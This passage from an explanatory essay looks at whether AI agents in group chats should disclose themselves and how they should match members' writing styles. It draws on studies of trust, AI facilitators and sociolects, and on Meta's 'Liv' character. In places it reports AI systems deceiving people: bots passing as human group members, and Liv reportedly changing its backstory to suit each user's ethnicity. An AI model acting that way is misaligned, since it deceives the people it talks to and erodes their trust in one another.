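If they are right, how much trust Dan loses depends on what he uses the AI for. People expect a director to write a dismissal letter himself, so using ChatGPT looks like a lack of care. Hardly anyone expects Dan to look for free tables by hand, so he should lose very little trust by adding Dinner Bot to the chat. An AI-written apology to Priya would be much closer to the dismissal letter. Dan's friends also already know him, so one disclosure will probably change their opinion of him less than it would a stranger's. Schilke and Reimann say their findings concern first encounters and may not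 apply to established relationships.

They also expect the penalty to shrink as using AI becomes normal. In the first part of the 2026 study, they asked 130 people about an acquaintance who had told them she used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Fifty-four had no concerns, even though choosing whom to interview matters far more than choosing where to eat.

The bargaining experiment shows that the person behind an agent can lose money as well as trust. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that they acted on behalf of a human. "AI" players earned £0.160 less per round than "human" players when the AI supposedly acted for itself, and £0.148 less when it supposedly acted for someone else. The researchers had expected people to treat an AI better if a person stood to gain from its earnings, but the difference between the two gaps could easily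 be chance. A moderate effect is still possible, since the test narrowly failed to rule one out.

If Dan's agent haggles over how to split the bill and says that it is an AI acting for him, Dan may pay more than if he had haggled himself. That gives people who use agents a financial reason to ignore the European Commission's advice that agents should say whom they act for.

### When someone finds a hidden AI

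Disclosure lowers trust, but Dan could lose more of it by keeping quiet. Schilke told Ober that trust falls further if somebody else reveals the AI, for example by running the text through a detector, and called this "the worst possible outcome". In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers describe the choice as a backlash now or the risk of a worse one later.

Whether silence protects Dan's reputation depends on how likely discovery is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would lose 15% of his friends' trust by telling them about the agent and 30% if they found out for themselves. On average, he loses less trust by staying silent only if the chance of discovery is below 15/30, or one half. If there is a 2% chance each week that the agent reveals itself, the chance that it has done so passes one half in the 35th week and reaches 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%, by the end of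 a year. Silence might therefore make sense for someone selling a keyboard to a stranger, but it is a poor plan for a friendship, which usually lasts long enough for discovery to become likely.

The calculation makes silence look better than it is, because it includes only the effect on Dan's reputation. The friends have been deceived whether or not they find out. Discovery can also damage trust between people who did nothing wrong, a worry Sara Gilbert raised after the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView.

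Brief experiments therefore also make hidden AIs look better than they are. Yan and colleagues' participants trusted supportive AI teammates about as much as human ones, but rated them without knowing which teammates were AIs. Luo's undisclosed bots had to go undetected only until the end of a call.

Still, there is little evidence on how discovery affects trust. Schilke and Reimann studied people who had used AI for their work, and none of their examples involved passing an AI off as a member of a group. That would probably damage trust more, because the members would lose both a person they thought they knew and their good opinion of whoever invented that person. If the cyclists on the forum discovered that Martin was an AI, some would have to reconsider years of advice.

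### What a human-like persona adds

The costs of a label would matter less if an AI could be useful without seeming human. The student discussions in *AI-human hybrid conversations* offer some evidence on this, since some threads had generic AIs and others had AIs with human personas. There were three threads of each kind. The students, all from one American marketing course, wrote about Thanksgiving memories and traditions under made-up names. In the threads with AI, one of four agents had a chance to post after every two human comments.

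The consent form warned every student that AI might take part, but the agents' posts carried no labels, and their names looked like everyone else's. The European Commission wouldn't accept such a general notice from a company, and the results suggest why. The warning gave students a reason to suspect one another but no way to identify the agents, and in the threads without AI, 61% of students thought someone was an AI, almost as many as in the threads with AI.

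The two kinds of AI wrote very differently.

| | No AI | Generic AI | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI posts with "I" or "my" | | 7% | 94% |
| AI posts with a question | | 68% | 54% |
| AI posts that a student answered | | 31% | 24% |
| Students who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Students who posted again | 56% | 55% | 58% |
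| "Felt heard" (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| "Would take part again" (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Most of the improvement in replies came with the generic AI. Adding a persona reduced the share of students without a reply by another six percentage points, or only about four people. Students in the persona threads answered one another more often than those in the generic threads, but no more often than students without any AI. The generic AI's questions may have drawn people into talking to it instead of to each other. With three threads of each kind, the difference may also be due to chance.

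However, only the generic AI made students feel significantly more heard than they did without AI. When one student recalled the year the family dog ate the Thanksgiving meal, the generic AI joked about the dog and asked, "Did you have enough left to salvage dinner?" The student then continued the story. The AI's reply was warm and informal without implying that the AI had similar experiences. An AI with a persona would more likely have told a Thanksgiving story of its own, thereby claiming lived experience.

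The generic AI hardly ever said "I", and students answered its posts at least as often as those of the AIs that said it constantly. This suggests that Marcus's proposal to ban the first person would have fewer drawbacks than one might expect.

The researchers also argue that a quick reply keeps people in the discussion. Students who got one within five minutes usually posted again, and without AI nobody got a reply that fast. But the share of students who posted again was about the same with and without AI, so the fast replies may mostly have reached people who were going to stay anyway. The AI clearly did reduce the number of people who were ignored. That is useful on a quiet forum, but in a group chat between old friends, someone who gets no answer probably wants one from a friend rather than an AI.

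No AI was labelled in any of the threads, so the students might have been less willing to answer the generic AI if they had known which posts it wrote.

### A facilitator with its own name

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), the AI had a role that no member had. The researchers put 414 people into groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone could see four of each candidate's ratings. The other six were split among the members, two each, so that every member's information favoured a different candidate. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for that candidate.

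Some groups had a facilitator called Quori in their chat. After new messages arrived, a language model scored three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, or arguing against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70, a language model wrote the message, but the system dropped it if somebody posted in the meantime. Quori was not given the right answer, and it had access to the candidates' ratings only where members mentioned them.

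The paper doesn't report how the researchers introduced quori to the participants, but they called it "the LLM facilitator" in a survey afterwards. Its instructions described it as an assistant and gave it no human name or life story. The researchers also instructed it to sound natural, but it can't have blended in very well, because members' messages averaged eight words, while quori's could run to 75 and often listed the ratings that had come up for each candidate.

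With quori in the chat, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) agreed on the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without a facilitator. The groups with quori also shared more of their private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 facts compared with 1.7.

Some of the gain may have come from the AI helping people to agree rather than improving their judgement. A group succeeded only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate. Still, the AI brought a large improvement without ever pretending to be a fourth member of the hiring committee.

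Quori also disagreed with people without upsetting them. About three-quarters of the people in its chats saw it argue against the group's favourite, yet they rated the flow of the discussion and the members' respect for one another about the same as people without a facilitator did. The undisclosed contrarian AIs in the earlier three-person chats had made people feel much less safe speaking up. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different questions and quori argued only now and then. But people more easily forgive objections from something whose job is to raise them than from an apparently human teammate who seems to dislike every idea.

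Córdova and colleagues did not test a version of quori that posed as a member, or one with a more or less prominent label, so a hidden facilitator might have done even better, or worse. They also didn't compare quori with human facilitators, and their groups were strangers solving a problem that had a right answer. Friends choosing a restaurant have no hidden ratings to pool, although one of them may have an allergy she hasn't mentioned.

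In a third set of groups, each member had a private version of quori that wrote only to them. These groups did exactly as well, with 26 of 46 choosing the best candidate, but people liked the private version less. The biggest difference was in whether they felt they were collaborating with it, where the shared facilitator scored 0.44 standard deviations higher. Some participants disliked the private messages because each member received different ones, and one wished that they were "universal info between all participants". A label wouldn't have met that complaint, because those members already knew about their own assistant but couldn't see the messages the other two received.

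## Whose style to match, and when matching backfires

The five friends know from a label what Dinner Bot is, but the bot still has to choose how to write when their styles differ. Suppose the friends average 6, 7, 8, 9 and 40 words per message. The mean is 14, which is longer than four of them write and about a third of what the fifth writes. The median is 8, which suits the four but ignores the fifth, since it would still be 8 if she averaged 400 words. Averaging over messages instead of people also favours the four. If each of them sends ten messages for every two of hers, the average message is about 9 words long.

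Say the fifth friend is Elena, who learned English as an adult and writes full sentences so that nobody misunderstands her. She might still prefer short replies, provided she knows the words. "loads of veggie stuff, mains like $18" is short, but she has to know what "veggie" and "mains" mean and work out that "like" means "about". Copying how people write makes sense only if they want to read the same style, and Elena probably doesn't.

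### Four rules for a mixed group

| Rule | What Dinner Bot does | What it means for Elena |
|---|---|---|
| Match the person addressed | Writes fragments to Dan and full sentences to Elena | She gets a familiar style, but everyone can see that the bot treats her differently |
| Match the majority | Writes about eight casual words to everyone | She has to decode slang from the bot as well as from her friends |
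| Follow the group's instruction | Writes however the friends have agreed | She is well served if she speaks up and the others listen |
| Match only formality and length | Writes short, relaxed messages in common words | She can read them easily, though they may leave out details she wants |

Matching the person addressed is closest to what people do in conversation, and it works well one to one. In a group, though, the others read the reply too. If the bot jokes with Dan and then answers Elena in a simple, careful sentence, she may feel that it is treating her English as a problem. That would be over-accommodation, even if the sentence was easy to read. The rule also doesn't cover replies to both of them at once.

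Matching the majority is simple and keeps the bot consistent, but it makes the conversation harder for the member who already has to work hardest. *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (2025) describes an experiment that put each of 31 Chinese speakers of English in a team with two native speakers. The researchers chose this mix because native speakers are often the majority at work, and non-native speakers can struggle to get a turn. A bot that writes like the majority adds one more fast, idiomatic participant. *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (2026) reviews more promising kinds of help, including live transcripts, which improved comprehension, and an agent that stepped in when one speaker dominated. This research is about spoken conversation, so it offers only indirect guidance on how Dinner Bot should write.

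Everyone in the group can see an explicit instruction and object to it. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI one-on-one for emotional support, also found that an AI's ability to follow instructions about its style helped build trust. One participant asked the AI to talk more conversationally, and it did.

Group members can give contradictory instructions, though. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever words a request most assertively, which is unlikely to be Elena. In *MAP*, Lee and Choi (2025) propose that the system collect what it knows about each user's wishes, show its analysis of the conflict, and then let the users correct the result. Their study, which had only 12 participants, found that people need to help check the outcome. In a chat about dinner, the bot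 could probably just ask once, "Short and casual OK for everyone?", and accept private answers.

Matching only formality and length seems the best default, because it keeps messages convenient without requiring Elena to learn anyone's slang. Whoever sets up the bot should describe these features concretely. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, gave eight models one-word style instructions and had another model compare the replies with neutral ones of similar length. In everyday conversation, asking for a "friendly" reply made six of the eight noticeably less "professional". Side effects like this were common, and attempts to correct them often weakened the requested style. An instruction such as "under 15 words, no slang" therefore leaves less to the model's associations than "be friendly", which may bring in jokes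 and slang nobody requested.

### When a chatbot keeps adjusting

Constant matching can disappoint even with one user and no conflict. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot was instructed throughout to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. For the others, before each reply, the system analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and gave the chatbot a new style instruction, such as to be casual and social.

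People were more satisfied with the steady version than with the adaptive one, by 0.35 standard deviations, and found it more personal. The researchers had predicted that people would prefer the adaptive version. People even rated the steady version as better at adapting to them (4.14 against 3.74 on a five-point scale). Differences in trust and rapport were not significant.

Brandt and Wang describe the failure as over-accommodation and suspect that the chatbot's style shifts from turn to turn made it seem incoherent. That is plausible, but the two versions had similar style matching scores on average, although the adaptive one's score held steady while the other's declined. The experiment is therefore better evidence against changing a chatbot's instructions often than against matching the user's style. It also used a small model, and a better one might have adjusted more smoothly.

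Some results also favour matching. Brandt and Wang cite earlier studies in which a chatbot that aligned its language with the user's made a task feel like less work, or seemed more trustworthy to people with a considerate way of talking. In *Generative Confidants*, ten participants received words and names they liked, such as "mate" and "brother", and when one wrote "lol", the AI wrote "LOL" back. But these participants had chosen to confide in an AI, and each talked to it alone. In a group, a bot that calls all five friends "mate" several times a day can become tiresome, even if the word is pleasant from a confidant.

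An adaptive system also has far more to react to in a group. If Dinner Bot changed its style every few messages, it would switch between Dan's fragments and Elena's paragraphs, and nobody would get to know how it writes. Choosing a style once and changing it only on request would avoid this.

### Speaking to one member in front of the others

How a labelled AI addresses people can matter as much as its vocabulary. The main early experiment, *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2022), put 185 people into 42 groups of three to six and gave each group 30 minutes to write an advertising slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, a program called FacilitatorBot found the member who had written the fewest messages or the fewest different words and tried to get them to contribute more.

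In four versions, the bot either named the quiet member or addressed everyone, in public or in a private message. In a fifth, it privately asked the most active member to draw the quiet one in. In a control version, it only said in general terms that balanced participation is valuable. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does nearly everything.

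| How the bot asked | Inequality of participation | Intrusive (1 to 7) | Embarrassing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the member in public | 0.19 | 3.75 | 3.91 |
| Named the member in private | 0.11 | 2.89 | 3.38 |
| Addressed everyone in public | 0.10 | 4.06 | 3.58 |
| Addressed "everyone" in private | 0.13 | 3.76 | 3.23 |
| General remark only | 0.15 | 4.34 | 4.12 |

Naming someone in public left participation significantly less equal than naming them in private or addressing everyone in public. Twenty participants who saw the public version mentioned people feeling embarrassed or withdrawing. Private messages avoided that, though some people found them easy to ignore.

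Going through another member was the gentlest method, with scores of 2.86 for intrusiveness and 2.93 for embarrassment. But the quiet member gets a friendly question from Priya and may not know that a bot prompted it. A group that values labels should be wary of an AI that works through its members this way.

The experiment had only seven groups for each version, and its bot sent prepared messages. All the participants were native English speakers. Someone like Elena, who may be quiet because she is still working out how to phrase her point, could find a public reminder worse than they did.

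*Inform, Explain, or Control* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study with 163 people, tested what else the bot should tell the person it prompts. When the bot explained its decision by giving the number of messages and different words the person had sent, people felt less embarrassed and understood the bot better. When it said that its detection method was 77% accurate, people contributed 28% less than with the other versions. Perhaps people who learned that the bot was often wrong felt free to ignore it.

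In the more recent experiment with quori, Córdova and colleagues found that people preferred a shared facilitator to private ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. The content of the messages may explain the difference. FacilitatorBot's messages were about a member's own silence, whereas nearly everyone using quori received summaries of the discussion, which are useful to the whole group. Dinner Bot could post the list of restaurants for everyone and ask Elena privately whether any of them suits her.

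Asking members whether they feel included isn't enough to show that such methods work. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real donations among charities. Participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, most often because those discussions felt inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. A friendly bot might likewise make the chat feel welcoming while Elena says as little as before.

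### African American English and queer slang

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want an AI to use their sociolect, the variety of a language that their social group uses. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English, all of them Black Americans, and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They got suggestions from an AI that used standard American English for one video, and from an AI that used their sociolect for the other.

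The researchers had GPT-4 write the phrases in advance and kept those that at least four out of five people recognised as the intended sociolect. They measured reliance by how often participants accepted a suggestion instead of working out the answer themselves. The main analysis included only participants who thought the AI had used the sociolect successfully. The differences in the table are in standard deviations.

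| | Speakers of African American English | Speakers of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher with standard English (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.21) | Lower with standard English (0.25) |
| Sense of social presence | No clear difference | Higher with queer slang (0.23) |
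| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No clear difference |

The researchers expected the sociolect to do better on every measure. It did better on only one, and for only one community, although most of the differences were small.

The comments help explain the results. Some speakers of African American English thought the AI sounded like a joke, and one disliked "the idea of AI using such language", especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Others found it relatable. Speakers of queer slang were more enthusiastic ("I enjoy being called diva!"), but some thought the AI used too much slang: "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly." This may be because the researchers had GPT-4 imitate RuPaul and other celebrities, and performers tend to exaggerate.

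Basoah and colleagues suggest that the two communities differ because many people learn African American English at home as children, whereas people usually pick up queer slang later. They also think some participants saw the AI as claiming an identity it couldn't have. The task probably mattered as well, because slang doesn't suit a factual quiz, the questions were in standard English, and participants couldn't chat with the AI.

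*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) used longer conversations and varied the strength of the dialect. Twelve students who often used African American English rated prepared dialogues with text chatbots. Standard English scored best on every quality, including warmth and trustworthiness, and the strongest dialect scored worst. The strongest versions respelled more than three words per turn to imitate pronunciation, which may have made them read like caricatures.

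With speech, by contrast, eight students preferred a chatbot with an African American voice to one with a standard American voice, and the best version combined that voice with standard wording. The sample is tiny, but it shows that people can welcome some signs of their community from a machine and dislike others.

The most favourable evidence comes from *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 104 Black Americans. Respondents generally wanted standard English in formal settings and were more open to African American English in casual ones, where many wanted to choose for themselves. They found automatic detection more acceptable for completing text messages, but there the AI is continuing the person's own writing, as Dan's agent would, rather than answering in their dialect, as Dinner Bot would.

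Another 228 Black Americans judged passages in which either a person or a model had continued someone's words. They generally found the models' African American English at least as authentic as the human text. They also didn't think it was mocking, except in one model's continuations of social media posts, which they rated slightly on the mocking side of neutral. Models can evidently write convincing dialect, but readers who find a passage authentic may still not want a bot to address them in that dialect.

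### "Liv"

Meta went well beyond borrowing a dialect with Liv, an AI character whose Instagram profile described her as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2". According to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), the company removed the profile in January 2025, along with those of 27 other AI characters it had launched in 2023. Critics had called it "digital blackface as a service". Meta said it was removing the accounts to fix a bug that stopped people from blocking them.

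PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025) shows the label "AI managed by Meta" on Liv's profile. A reader who knew exactly what Liv was could still object that a company had presented a machine as having two children and belonging to two communities, and changing the label would not have answered that objection.

Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, asked the bot, Liv, about its creators, and it replied that they were mostly white and included no Black people. Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts, Including A "Black Queer Momma"* reports that Liv also said it changed its backstory to suit the user's apparent ethnicity. Neither answer is reliable, because chatbots often make up facts about themselves. But if the second was true, Liv was adapting its backstory as well as its style to each user. Two members of a group chat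 could then have compared notes and found that Liv had given them different backstories.

### Being understood and belonging

An AI can adapt to a group so that people understand it, by being brief and using common words, the language the group is writing in and the technical terms it needs. It can also borrow the signs by which members recognise one another, such as in-jokes, nicknames, a dialect, and "we" when it refers to a shared past. On the forum for people who restore old bicycles, an AI has to say "bottom bracket", because no other term is as clear, but it doesn't need to use the regulars' nickname for people who buy new bikes.

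Labelling the AI removes most of the worry about deception, but there are still good reasons to treat adapting to be understood differently from adopting signs of belonging. Members can check whether the first has worked, and they can say a message is too long or confusing without accusing anyone of disrespect. Signs of belonging, such as a nickname between old friends, get their meaning from who uses them.

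Too much matching can also offend people more than too little. In Basoah and colleagues' experiment, some people called the AI bland when it was too plain, while some felt mocked when it used too much of a sociolect. Since a bot can't easily tell beforehand who will enjoy being called "diva", it makes sense for it to start plain and let people ask for more of the sociolect.

The distinction isn't perfectly clear. One speaker of African American English told Basoah and colleagues that the AI was easier to understand when it used the dialect, although far more participants described the standard version as comprehensible.

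But refusing to use a community's language can also exclude that community. Sandoval and colleagues point out that speakers of African American English already have to change how they talk so that technology will understand them. They cite 2020 research in which speech recognition systems from large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A bot that answers "lol" with "lol" but always answers African American English in standard English treats one casual style as normal and the other as something to correct.

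The reply is right that an AI should understand every member's dialect and never make anyone rephrase a message just to sound more standard. It is also right that a permanent ban on writing in a dialect would override people who want the option. But that doesn't mean an AI should switch to a dialect whenever it detects one, let alone guess someone's dialect from a name or photograph. Basoah and colleagues' results suggest that many people would dislike that.

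In a group, it also matters who asks. If Elena wants the bot to answer her in Spanish, she is asking to be understood, and the bot can add a translation for the others. If four friends ask it to write in African American English because they find it funny, and the fifth grew up speaking it, the bot shouldn't go by majority vote. The fifth friend should be able to refuse, and the bot should ask them privately so they don't have to explain to the others what is wrong with the joke.
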